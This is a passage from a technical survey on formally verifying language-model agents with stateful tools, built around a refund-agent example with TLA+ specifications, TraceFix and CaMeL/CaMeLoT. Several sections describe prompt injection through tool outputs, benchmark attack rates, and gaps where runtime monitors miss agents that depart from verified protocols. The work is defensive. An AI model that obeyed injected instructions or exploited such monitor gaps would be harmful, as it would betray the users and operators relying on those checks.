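The alternative is a fairness assumption, for example that an agent that remains able to pay will eventually pay. In an operating system, the scheduler's code can justify assuming that every waiting program gets its turn, but nothing comparable justifies a fairness assumption for a language model.

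PC2 uses a deadline and a trusted program, called the control step, that runs repeatedly between the agent's calls. In the travel example, if waiting longer could leave too little time before the deadline, the control step ends the contract and returns the money set aside for the travel agency, without needing the agent's cooperation. PC2's proofs don't generally show that a tool call finishes, because the model of a tool also covers calls that never do. However, if the deadline is a clause of the contract, the agent cannot prove that a call is acceptable when the model allows that call to run past the deadline.

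ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, goes less far. If a rule requires the agent's next action after some event to be a particular tool call, ContrAgent rejects every other action and tells the agent which tool to call. The agent can still end the session without making the call, in which case ContrAgent records a violation. If the rule only requires the call eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent of the unfinished task at the end of the session.

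### Changes between the check and the call

A precondition may be true when the runtime tests it and false by the time the tool acts. Suppose two agents, K and M, are working on order 12:

1. The runtime tests q(12) = unpaid for agent K. The result is true.
2. The runtime tests q(12) = unpaid for agent M. The result is also true.
3. K pays €80.
4. M pays €80.

Both payments passed their test, and the customer received two refunds. The 1976 paper by Owicki and Gries contains a method for finding such problems. One must prove that no process can take a step that falsifies a fact another process relies on. K relies on q(12) = unpaid between steps 1 and 3. A payment by M makes this false, so the proof fails there.

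The fix is to test and update the variable in one indivisible step. The shop can't include the payment company in its own database transaction, but it can reserve the refund first. A single transaction checks that q(12) = unpaid and changes it to "reserved", and the payment goes out only after that. Agent M would find the order reserved and couldn't pay. The automaton needs an extra state for reserved orders, and the shop needs a procedure for reservations whose payments are never confirmed.

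Reservations can't stop time from passing, so an approval may still expire while the agent is preparing its payment. PC2 handles such changes with what Ciliberto and colleagues call a delayed obligation. The agent chooses a number n and must prove, from a particular view of the state, that the call would still be acceptable after any changes that could occur within n control steps. If more than n steps have passed by the time the proof has been checked, the call doesn't run.

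For example, suppose the approval for order 12 expires at 10:00 and the agent's view dates from 9:50. Each control step takes at most two minutes and the payment takes at most one. With n = 4, the payment finishes by 9:59 at the latest, so the proof succeeds. With n = 5, it could finish as late as 10:01, so no proof exists. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof, but the proof then has to cover more possible changes.

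The PC2 paper deals with one agent under one contract. If a second agent used the same tools, the tool models would have to describe anything it might do as an outside change. If the second agent could refund order 12 at any moment, the first could never prove that rule 2 would stay true. To avoid this, the shop would need to give one agent exclusive control of each order's refunds.

A Hoare triple also leaves out what happens during a call. A tool might update an address by deleting the old one and then adding the new one. Its postcondition is true at the end, but another program might look up the address between those two steps and find nothing. PC2's tool models include these intermediate states, so its clauses must hold throughout the call.

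### Requirements that no single trace can settle

Storing history helps only when a rule judges each trace separately. Some requirements concern the whole set of traces that a system can produce.

**Possibility.** Linear formulas cannot state that an approved refund can always still be paid, and neither can any other rule about single traces. Suppose that in system 1 the agent can either wait or pay at every moment after approval. In system 2, a fault has disabled the payment tool, so the agent can only wait. The requirement is true of system 1 and false of system 2. But every trace of system 2 is also a trace of system 1, one in which the agent waits forever. Any rule that all traces of system 1 satisfy is therefore also satisfied by all traces of system 2, where the requirement is false.

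With a model of the tools, one can calculate the set of states from which payment is still reachable. A precondition could then stop the agent from leaving this set. A log of past calls can't replace the model in this calculation.

**Probability.** Two systems can have the same possible traces but produce them with different probabilities. One agent might pay 99% of approved refunds and another 50%. Dantas and colleagues describe PCTL, a logic for stating requirements about these probabilities. In PCTL, P≥0.99[F *pay*] means that the probability of an eventual payment is at least 0.99. A precondition can check, for example, that a stored estimate of fraud risk is below 1%, but this doesn't show that the estimate is right.

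**Information flow.** Suppose the shop gives each customer a secret fraud score, and customers must not learn anything about their score from the agent's messages. Whether "your refund needs a review" reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written if the score had been different. The requirement therefore compares two runs. If they differ only in the score, the customer must see the same messages in both.

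Consider three agents whose behaviour depends only on whether the score is low or high:

| Agent | Message when the score is low | Message when the score is high | Does the message reveal the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "needs a review" | "needs a review" | no |
| 2 | "approved" | "approved" | no |
| 3 | "approved" | "needs a review" | yes |

No formula of ordinary linear-time temporal logic can express the requirement. All the traces of agents 1 and 2 would have to satisfy such a formula. But agent 3's low-score trace is also a trace of agent 2, and its high-score trace is also a trace of agent 1, so agent 3 would satisfy the formula too, although its messages reveal the score. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements "hyperproperties" in a paper of that name (2010). Later logics express them with formulas that refer to several traces at once. One can also check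 some of them by running two copies of a model with different secrets and comparing their outputs.

While an agent is running, only one trace exists, so systems use stricter or cruder rules that apply to a single trace. For instance, the runtime could hide the score from the agent altogether. Xiao and colleagues tested such a rule against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. Their rule marks a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user had not mentioned it, then blocks actions, such as sending an email, whose target is both untrusted and outside the set of legitimate targets for the task.

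Xiao and colleagues applied the rule to recorded runs of 22 language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, and the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The rule might do worse in real deployments, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. In the rest, the injected text led the agent to make a harmful call using only legitimate values. The rule checks a single trace and did not detect this influence, but comparing the run with one that lacked the injected text could expose it.

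### Is the problem in the logic, the state or the view?

A rule may be impossible to check because the logic cannot express it, because the state lacks a fact the rule depends on, or because the state contains that fact but the checker cannot observe it. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

| Requirement | Cause of the problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An approved refund can always still be paid | Linear-time logic cannot express possibility | Use branching-time logic and a model of the tools |
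| The agent pays at most one refund per order, but the shop stores only the total refunded | The state doesn't include the number of payments | Store the automaton's state for each order |
| The refund goes to the original payment method, which never appears in the trace | The order database has the fact, but the checker doesn't receive it | Let the checker query the database |

A more powerful logic doesn't make up for missing data. The formula G(*read* → O *auth*) expresses rule 1 exactly, but nobody can evaluate it on a log that leaves out authentication. The same-state argument also applies to the checker's view. If two histories look the same to the checker and only one permits the next call, the checker must either allow a forbidden call or block a permitted one. In such cases PC2 always blocks the call, because its proofs must cover every state consistent with the view.

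Kamath and colleagues solve the third problem in the table with an expression, *state()*, which lets a rule refer to a tool's stored data. While the language model is generating a tool call, their system fetches the data that the rules mention. A rule still can't refer to the result of the call that the model is generating, because that result doesn't exist yet.

In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues left this problem unsolved when they wrote contracts for τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow a written policy. The contracts covered 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that needed facts from the benchmark's database, so an agent could satisfy every contract and still break the policy.

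Some facts are not in any database. If the policy requires the customer to confirm a refund by telephone and nobody logs the call, the shop has to start logging such calls before it can check the requirement.

### Contracts with temporal conditions

Some contract languages let programmers write rules about sequences directly. Disney, Flanagan and McCarthy, in *Temporal Higher-Order Contracts* (2011), developed one for the programming language Racket. An ordinary contract restricts *how* a program may call a function, and theirs also restricts *when*. One example is a rule that a program must not read from a file after closing it. In their notation, rule 2 would look roughly like this:

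not ... call(pay_refund, ?o) ... call(pay_refund, o)

The dots stand for any sequence of events, and ?o stores the order number so that the system can compare the second call with it. The system compiles such a pattern into an automaton that reads every call and return. There is no limit on how many order numbers the automaton may have to store, so it can have infinitely many states, and the system builds them only as needed.

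Disney and colleagues define a contract as a computable set of traces that is closed under prefixes, meaning that if it allows a trace, it also allows every beginning of that trace. Their monitors can enforce any such contract without changing correct runs. Rule 3 doesn't fit this definition, because it allows an approval followed by a payment but not a completed trace that stops after the approval. Their contracts therefore cover safety but not liveness.

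Preconditions on a richer state can enforce everything these contracts can, by the argument for safety properties. The advantage of the contracts is that they keep the whole rule in one place. Enforcing rule 1 with preconditions requires `authenticate` to set *logged_in*, `read_order` to test it, and any logout tool to clear it. If a programmer adds a tool for switching between customers and forgets to make it update the variable, the rule fails silently. A temporal contract that doesn't mention the new tool has a similar weakness, but the programmer has only one rule to correct.

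In one of the paper's examples, two programs play noughts and crosses, and neither may mark a square that is already full. The contract stores every move. The paper notes that the contract could instead read the board, which already records the moves, but this means calling a function of the program, and the call might affect the game. A shop has the same choice between storing its own record of refunds and querying the payment database before each payment.

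Temporal contracts are easy to get wrong. Disney and colleagues first describe a lock by listing its permitted sequence, in which acquiring and releasing alternate. That contract would reject any new function later added to the lock. They then forbid specific mistakes instead, such as acquiring the lock twice in a row, but this version lets a program release a lock it never acquired. They need two more versions to fix both problems. For the refund agent, a contract that listed "authenticate, read, ask, pay" as the only permitted sequence would likewise reject a parcel-tracking tool if the shop added one.

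ContrAgent applies temporal contracts to language-model agents. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For instance, if the policy service provides valid authorisation data, the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the data are invalid, ContrAgent attributes the fault to the environment, not the agent. The contracts use temporal logic on finite traces, and ContrAgent keeps totals and call counts in separate counters so that the automata stay finite.

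On SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of making an agent comply:

| Method | Completed tasks that the procedure permits | Blocked tasks that it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

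The contracts came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses to define correct behaviour. The results therefore show that ContrAgent can enforce a clear procedure without blocking much legitimate work. They are weaker evidence that it can do the same for vague policies, where someone must first decide what the rules mean.

As in the chain from `authenticate` to `read_order`, a truthful postcondition can be too weak to imply the next precondition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from a list library in *Function Contracts and Beyond*. The functions that add and remove an item had correct postconditions, but these guaranteed only that the result was *some* list. The length function requires that the list not be too long. After a program added two items and removed one, this precondition couldn't be proved, although the list clearly had one item. Stronger postconditions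 solved the problem. They guarantee that adding an item returns the old list with the new item in front, and that removing an item returns the old list without the first copy of that item, or the unchanged list if the item wasn't there.

Their system, Accord, adds a protocol that describes the permitted sequences of calls and the facts that each call must pass on to the next. Li and colleagues used it to prove, under stated assumptions, that 259 functions have no memory errors. While reviewing a restriction on the order of calls in a cryptographic library, they also found a real error that let the program read past the end of a block of memory. Accord's guarantee for sequences holds only if the calling program follows the protocol, so when the caller is a language model, the runtime has to enforce it.

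In *Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking*, Amilon and Gurov (2025) combine contracts with temporal logic in another way. Their example is a program that switches on a lorry's backup steering if the main steering fails. They first prove that each function satisfies its contract. They then build a simpler model in which the contracts replace the functions, and use it to check rules about the program's endless main loop. The model can be written in TLA+, for the model checker TLC, or in the language of nuXmv, another model checker. Each contract becomes a single step from one state to the next, so the model leaves out everything that happens inside a function. For the refund agent, each step of the main loop could be any permitted tool call, and the tool's contract would determine which states could follow.

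## How does TLA+ check an agent that uses stateful tools?

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, MongoDB and Datadog have used it to find design errors in distributed systems. Its core is the logic Leslie Lamport presented in *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1994).

An action is a formula about two consecutive states. A plain variable stands for the value before the step and a primed variable for the value after it, so x′ = x + 1 is true of any step that raises x by one. Lamport's new idea was to use such formulas inside temporal logic. Actions suit an agent's tools well because a tool's contract also relates the state before a call to the state after it.

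An action places no restriction on variables it doesn't mention. If the action for a payment left out the customer's login, the specification would allow the payment to log the customer out. A specification must therefore state which variables stay the same, using the keyword UNCHANGED.

### A specification of the refund agent

Here is a complete specification for one customer and one order. The symbol /\ means "and", \\/ means "or", ~ means "not", and \\\* begins a comment.

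```
---------------------- MODULE Refund ----------------------
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES logged_in,  \* has the customer logged in?
          status,     \* the shop's record of the refund
          sent        \* refunds the payment company has sent
vars == <<logged_in, status, sent>>

Init == logged_in = FALSE /\ status = "new" /\ sent = 0

Authenticate == /\ ~logged_in
                /\ logged_in' = TRUE
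                /\ UNCHANGED <<status, sent>>

ReadOrder    == /\ logged_in
                /\ UNCHANGED vars

AskApproval  == /\ logged_in
                /\ status = "new"
                /\ status' = "approved"
                /\ UNCHANGED <<logged_in, sent>>

PayConfirmed == /\ status = "approved"
                /\ sent' = sent + 1
                /\ status' = "paid"
                /\ UNCHANGED logged_in

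PayReplyLost == /\ status = "approved"
                /\ sent' = sent + 1
                /\ UNCHANGED <<logged_in, status>>

HandOver     == /\ status = "approved"
                /\ status' = "handed_over"
                /\ UNCHANGED <<logged_in, sent>>

Next == \/ Authenticate \/ ReadOrder \/ AskApproval
        \/ PayConfirmed \/ PayReplyLost \/ HandOver

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

AtMostOnce == sent <= 1
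Completes  == (status = "approved") ~>
              (status \in {"paid", "handed_over"})
===========================================================
```

Init describes the initial state. Each action consists of conditions without primes, which must hold before the step, and conditions with primes, which describe the result. The next-state relation, Next, is true of any step that satisfies at least one action.

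The specification does not determine which action happens, so a checker has to consider every choice. For example, once the refund has been approved, the language model may read the order again, pay, or hand the case to a person. PayConfirmed and PayReplyLost are two outcomes of the same call to `pay_refund`. The company sends the money in both, but in PayReplyLost its confirmation never reaches the shop.

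Spec combines these parts. In TLA+, [] means "always", and [Next]_vars is true of a step that either satisfies Next or leaves all three variables unchanged. Steps that leave the variables unchanged, called stuttering steps, make it possible to combine specifications, because one part of a system can stay the same while another changes. Here they also cover a failed login, a refused approval and a payment request lost on its way to the company, since none of these changes a variable.

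The last two definitions are rules to check. AtMostOnce is rule 2, and Completes is rule 3. In Completes, P ~> Q ("P leads to Q") is short for G(P → F Q).

The model can't check rule 1 because a read changes none of its variables, so it looks like a stuttering step. Checking rule 1 would require a history variable that records reads, and checking rule 4 would require a clock.

### A retry that pays twice

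TLC is the standard model checker for TLA+. It starts from the initial states, uses Next to generate every possible successor, and continues from each state it has not seen before. It tests the invariants in each new state. Because it searches breadth-first, it normally finds a shortest sequence of steps that leads to a violation.

For AtMostOnce, a shortest violation has four steps:

| Action | logged_in | status | sent |
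|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | false | new | 0 |
| Authenticate | true | new | 0 |
| AskApproval | true | approved | 0 |
| PayReplyLost | true | approved | 1 |
| PayConfirmed | true | paid | 2 |

The agent never reads the order, because the model doesn't require a read before approval. It pays €80, gets no reply, and pays again, so the customer receives €160.

Both payments satisfy a reasonable contract written from the agent's side:

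{*status* = approved} `pay_refund` {*status* = paid, or no reply arrived and *status* = approved}

The shop's final record is also consistent, since it shows one approved refund and one confirmation. The error appears only because the model goes beyond the shop's database and includes *sent*, which describes the payment company's side.

Marking the refund as paid when the request goes out would prevent the second payment, as it does in the automaton for rule 2. But if the request were lost, the customer would receive nothing. The agent can't tell a lost request from a lost reply, so a good repair has to make it safe to send the request again.

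The usual method is an idempotency key, an identifier that the shop attaches to the request. The company remembers the key, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it repeats the original answer without sending more money. In the specification, both payment actions get a new line for *sent*:

```
/\ sent' = IF sent = 0 THEN 1 ELSE sent
```

The model has only one order and one key, so *sent* = 0 means the company has not yet seen the key. AtMostOnce now holds. The model has seven reachable states. One is before login, and the other six are after it: new, approved, approved with the money already sent, paid, handed over, and handed over with the money already sent.

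If a reply gets lost and the agent then hands over the case, the employee who receives it sees an approved refund with no confirmation and might well pay it by hand. TLC doesn't report this second payment, because the model contains no action for the employee. The shop could forbid the dangerous state with another invariant, *status* = "handed_over" ⇒ *sent* = 0, and TLC would return a counterexample with three steps after login: approval, lost reply and handover. Before paying, the employee should ask the company whether it has received the key.

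The repair also assumes that every retry carries the same key. If the language model generated a new key for each call, the company would treat the retry as a new refund. The runtime should therefore compute the key from the approval, outside the language model's control. The company must keep the key for as long as the agent might retry.

### Does every approved refund finish?

With the key in place, Completes still fails. In the counterexample, the agent logs in, obtains approval and then does nothing forever. Spec allows this because it permits any number of stuttering steps. Learn TLA+'s online tutorial *Temporal Properties* explains that, by default, the system is assumed to be able to crash at the worst possible time.

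A fairness assumption rules out some of these runs. An action is enabled in a state if some next state would satisfy it. Write *enabled*(A) for this condition, where A must change at least one variable. In the notation used for rule 3 earlier, weak and strong fairness are

WF(A): G(G *enabled*(A) → F A)

SF(A): G(G F *enabled*(A) → F A).

Weak fairness means that if an action A stays enabled from some moment on, it eventually happens. Strong fairness means that A eventually happens if it keeps becoming enabled, even with interruptions. Suppose the payment company's service goes down every night and the shop has no handover. Under weak fairness, the customer might never get the money, because each outage makes the payment impossible again. Strong fairness rules this out, because the payment becomes possible after every outage.

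In the refund model without outages, weak fairness is enough:

| Assumption added to Spec | Does Completes hold? | What it requires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Nothing |
| WF_vars(PayConfirmed) | Yes | The language model eventually pays and the reply arrives |
| WF_vars(HandOver) | Yes | The runtime eventually hands over any refund that stays approved |

Both assumptions make the formula true. The one about HandOver can rest on ordinary code, such as the countdown described earlier, but the one about PayConfirmed depends on a language model's choices and on the network.

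Even then, the formula sets no time limit. Loncaric concludes in *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems* that a company may let such a process go down only briefly and needs to monitor how long work has been waiting.

Many specifications assume WF_vars(Next), meaning that the system keeps changing as long as it can. This also makes Completes true in the repaired model, but only because reading an order changes no variable, so an agent that reads forever doesn't satisfy the assumption. If someone added a variable that flipped at every read, even just to record more detail, the agent could satisfy the assumption by reading forever, and Completes would fail.

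Fairness assumptions can also rule out too many runs. If a specification assumes that the refund is eventually paid, it excludes every run with a handover, because the model never reaches "paid" after one. TLC then ignores those runs when checking other liveness rules. Lamport calls a specification machine closed if every finite run that Init and Next permit can continue in a way that also satisfies the fairness assumption. Weak or strong fairness for actions that are part of Next always meets this condition, which is a good reason to use these forms.

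If a finite model can violate a liveness rule, it has a violating run that ends in a repeating loop, so TLC can find the violation without following an infinite run. TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC* describes how TLC combines the graph of states with the formula and searches the result for such loops. When TLC checks Completes without fairness, the loop is a single state in which the refund stays approved.

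### Proof instead of search

TLC needs a finite model. TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, checks mathematical proofs instead, and these can cover infinitely many states. For the repaired refund agent, let *Inv* be the statement that *sent* is 0 or 1. The proof is the same induction as for contracts, written in TLA+:

1. Init ⇒ *Inv*
2. *Inv* ∧ [Next]_vars ⇒ *Inv*′
3. Therefore Spec ⇒ []*Inv*

Line 2 is easy to prove because only payments change *sent*, and only from 0 to 1. The same argument applies to every order, so the proof is no harder for a million orders than for ten.

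Finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part. The statement "if the status is paid, the company has sent exactly one refund" is true in all seven reachable states, but it fails line 2 because it also allows an unreachable state in which the refund is approved and the company has already sent two refunds. Confirming the payment in that state would produce a paid order with two refunds. Adding *sent* ≤ 1 to the statement excludes that state and makes the proof work.

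TLC can help find such gaps. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes tools that let an AI agent give TLC a proposed invariant as the initial condition, so the search starts from every state the invariant allows. If a step then breaks the invariant, the counterexample shows the agent what to add. TLAPS checks the final proof.

Liveness proofs are harder. Leonard (2026) used TLAPS in 2018 to prove that, in a protocol that carries data between virtual machines, the received data always match the sent data. He couldn't prove that data eventually arrive, because TLAPS then supported very little temporal logic. Newer versions support it properly, but in *Proving liveness with TLAPM*, the TLA+ researcher Stephan Merz replied to Jindal (2025) that there were very few examples of such proofs so far.

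Strelbytska and colleagues avoid TLAPS by translating specifications into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that can check proofs of both safety and liveness. Their automatic translator produced 5,160 usable problems, and a language model found machine-checked proofs for 3,094 of them. The proofs are about the specifications, and connecting them to running code remains future work.

### How states multiply

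Suppose the customer has ten orders. After login, each order can be in any of the six states regardless of the others, so there are

6¹⁰ = 60,466,176

combinations, plus the one state before login. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, report that TLC searched a model with 7.7 million states in 45 seconds. At that rate, ten orders would take about six minutes, but twenty would take nearly 700 years.

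History variables further increase the number of states. The one used to check rule 1 records whether the agent has read each order, which doubles the number of states per order. Ten orders would then have 12¹⁰ combinations, or about 62 billion.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of orders in the model. A model with two orders has only 37 states and is still large enough to show the double payment, which takes only one order. But a small model misses errors that take more orders. For example, if the shop may refund at most €200 a day and each refund is €80, refunds can't exceed the limit in a model with fewer than three orders.

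A constraint can also stop TLC from continuing past certain states, for instance once *sent* reaches 3. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, warns that such constraints can prevent liveness checks. TLC checks liveness on infinite runs, and a constraint may cut a run off before it forms a loop.

Symmetry saves states without removing orders. If the ten orders are interchangeable, it doesn't matter *which* order is paid and which is new, only how many orders are in each state. There are

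C(15, 5) = 3,003

ways to distribute ten orders over six states, so TLC can examine 3,003 representatives in place of 60 million combinations.

Finding the representatives takes time, however. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (Vanlightly, 2024) gives one example in which symmetry cuts 42,228 states to 193, and another in which it makes the check slower. With two sets of six interchangeable parts, TLC took five minutes to start and then a second to find 210 states. Without symmetry, it found all 15,625 states in 20 seconds. The added time grows with the number of ways to rearrange the parts, which was 6! × 6! = 518,400 in that example. Ten orders have 10! = 3,628,800 rearrangements, seven times as many, so symmetry might well take longer than the six-minute search it replaces.

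Symmetry also requires that the specification treat all orders alike. If one order has priority and the model's state doesn't include this, merging could hide an error. Loncaric stresses that TLC's symmetry reduction works only for safety properties. For example, if two orders take turns awaiting payment, merging makes this look the same as one order waiting forever, although only waiting forever violates rule 3.

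Abstraction replaces detailed states with a smaller set. The refund model already relies on it heavily, since it leaves out the language model's text and keeps only the choice of tool call. Dantas and colleagues point out that a language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens at each step, so searching its text exhaustively is impossible.

For rule 4, abstracting time shrinks the model but can make the checker reject true statements. A clock that counts the minutes since approval, up to 24 hours, would add more than 1,400 values per order. A simpler model replaces the clock with a variable *expired* and an action that may set it to true at any time after approval. This model includes every sequence of events that can really occur, so if no payment follows an expiry in the model, none does in reality. But it also includes approvals that expire after one second, so the checker would reject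 the true statement that an agent that always pays within an hour of approval never finds its approval expired.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique, handles such false alarms by adding detail to the model only when a counterexample turns out to be impossible. Dantas and colleagues suggest using it for agents, with little detail for calls that only read data and more for risky ones.

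Their survey finds that verified agent systems have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can involve 100 or more. The range is only a rough guide, partly because some of those systems are runtime monitors rather than model checkers. The number of actions is also a poor measure of difficulty, because the refund agent's model has seven states even if the agent makes a thousand calls. Long plans become a problem when each action adds new facts that later actions depend on.

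### Checking how several agents coordinate

TraceFix, the system that Xia and colleagues built, applies TLC to teams of agents that work at the same time, share resources and send each other messages. Such teams can end in deadlock, where every agent waits for another, or livelock, where they keep acting without making progress. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the shared resources and the permitted messages. Most resources are locks, which only one agent may hold at a time.
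2. It writes each agent's part of the protocol in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+.
3. TLC checks that no deadlock can occur, that no two agents hold the same lock, and that all locks are free and all messages read when the agents finish.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol, and TLC checks it again.
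5. Once the check passes, each agent receives its part of the protocol in its instructions. A runtime monitor rejects any use of a lock or message that the original list doesn't contain.

Where an agent has a decision to make, the PlusCal code lists the options, and TLC explores all of them.

In one counterexample, a developer held the lock on the code and waited for the build server, while a program that tests new code held the build server and waited for the code. The repair ensured that neither ever held one lock while requesting the other.

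In a harder case, seven agents wrote a survey article. A data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. If a reviewer asked for a revision, the researcher sent the analyst a second request, which the analyst never read. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. TLC found this deadlock in a run of 97 steps. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

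In the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 designed protocols for 48 tasks in 16 settings, such as software development and drug research. TLC accepted 30 of the 48 protocols at the first attempt, and the others needed one to four repairs each. The first attempt succeeded for 14 of 16 easy tasks but only 4 of 16 hard ones. All nine tasks that involved locks but no messages passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. Each final check took less than a minute.

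Xia and colleagues then ran the agents 3,456 times, using two smaller models and up to two deliberately injected faults per run. The results for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row, were:

| How the agents coordinated | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the instructions, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the instructions, without the monitor's checks on locks and messages | 69.7% | 21.1% |
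| A separate program handled all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The separate program prevented most deadlocks but couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so many runs ended before reaching their last objectives. These figures mainly compare ways of enforcing a protocol and don't show how much TLC's check contributed.

Xia and colleagues measured that directly in a smaller experiment. For 15 tasks, they compared a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed, using the same monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) under the flawed protocol and 19 of 135 (14.1%) under the verified one. The benefit was largest when tools failed. In one software task without faults, the agents met all objectives under either protocol, so ordinary fault-free testing would not have distinguished the two. With two injected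 faults, they met all objectives under the verified protocol but only 70.8% under the flawed one.

The experiment requires a failed protocol for each task, so it presumably leaves out the 30 tasks that passed on the first attempt, where TLC had nothing to improve.

### Why do verified protocols still fail?

TLC checked a protocol in which every agent follows its steps in order. In the real runs, each agent is a language model that has read those steps but may depart from them. The monitor checks whether an agent may use a particular lock or message, but not whether it does so at the right time. An agent can therefore request a second lock when it should first have released another, leaving two agents waiting for each other. An equivalent monitor for the refund agent would allow `pay_refund` before `ask_approval`, because both tools are on its list of permitted tools. Xia and colleagues attribute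 the remaining 8.8% in the main experiment to agents departing from the protocol's steps, and propose tracking each agent's current step.

TraceFix doesn't check liveness, so agents could end up in a livelock even if they followed a verified protocol perfectly. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, and a rule that every run must end would reject protocols that allow this. Limiting the number of revisions and then handing the draft to a person would satisfy the rule, but it would also change the task.

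The checks also assume that at most three messages wait in any queue. If a run of the model exceeds this bound, TLC reports a violation. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with bounds of five and seven on five of the hardest tasks. Four passed at every bound, while the fifth task exceeded the five-minute limit at all of them, including the original bound of three.

When TLC timed out on a hard task, the repair sometimes simplified how the protocol handled retries. This made the model small enough to check, but the real agents could still retry. In the comparison of failed and verified protocols, the tasks with timeouts showed mixed results, and one showed no benefit. A similar simplification would hide the refund agent's error. Without PayReplyLost, the original specification satisfies AtMostOnce, so it would pass TLC even though the shop still pays twice.

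## Can an agent's plan be checked before it runs?

The TLA+ model of the refund agent has to allow every permitted tool call at every step. If the agent writes down its plan first, a checker can examine that particular plan and reject it before any money moves.

Ordinary agents pick each tool call after reading the last result, so they have no plan to check in advance. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that the language model first write a structured workflow of tool calls, which a verifier must accept before any of it runs.

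In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the language model writes a plan with a single call that deletes `*.txt`. The plan satisfies the obvious postcondition, that the two files no longer exist, but it also deletes every other text file. The specification needs another condition, that all other files stay unchanged, which TLA+ expresses with `UNCHANGED`. With that condition, the verifier rejects the plan before it runs.

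### From a Python plan to a model checker

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, already makes an agent commit to a program. A privileged language model turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text such as emails, but has no tools. An injected instruction can therefore corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

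These policies judge one call at a time, while the plan is running. They have no natural way to require that a ticket the agent opens is later closed. The system in *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before the first call. Here is a plan for the refund agent in the same style:

```
authenticate("c7@example.com")
order = read_order(12)
reply = ask_approval(12, order.price)
if reply == "approved":
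    pay_refund(12, order.price)
```

CaMeLoT would handle it as follows:

1. **Find the regions.** CaMeLoT parses the plan and divides it into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops. CaMeL's Python excludes arbitrary `while` loops, so the possible orders of execution are visible in the text.
2. **Label the values.** There are four labels, from most to least trustworthy: constants in the plan, values from the user, tool outputs, and outputs of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trustworthy of their labels. Here `order.price` counts as untrusted unless the shop has marked `read_order` as a trusted tool.
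3. **Build a finite-state machine.** Each point in the program becomes a state. The machine also records facts about the past, such as whether the plan has already called `authenticate`. A conditional becomes a free choice between its branches, and a loop becomes a free choice between another round and leaving.
4. **Check the rules.** The model checker nuXmv tests the machine against rules in CTL, a branching-time logic with the symbols A and E.
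5. **Repair the plan.** If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes the path in ordinary language, and the privileged model rewrites the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the budget for repairs runs out.

Rule 1 becomes AG(*call_read_order* → *authenticate_called*). The plan passes because every path calls `authenticate` first. If the first two lines were swapped, nuXmv would return the path that leads to the early read.

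In the researchers' example, a plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from the messages, and sends a message to that address. A rule requires every recipient to be trusted. The plan becomes a sequence of five states, and in the fourth the agent sends a message to an address labeled untrusted, which breaks the rule.

Unlike the agents in TraceFix, which may depart from their verified protocol, CaMeL's interpreter executes the same program that the checker accepted.

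### What did CaMeLoT catch?

The first experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. CaMeL has 28 security policies for AgentDojo functions with side effects, and *CaMeLoT* reports that the static check fully covers 22 of them. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

The researchers then ran both systems on 97 tasks, with plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system, which a stronger planner would probably improve. The other 75 divide like this:

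| | CaMeL allowed the plan | CaMeL blocked the plan |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allowed the plan | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocked the plan | 7 | 17 |

The two systems disagreed on 16 tasks, mostly because CaMeL blocked plans for reasons that appear only at run time. CaMeLoT alone blocked seven plans, probably because its static labels were too coarse. Six of the seven came from the suite of office tasks, where the labels were coarsest. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for only one of the 14 functions there that return data. For example, the description of a calendar event is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT cannot determine the author at planning time, so it treats the text as untrusted.

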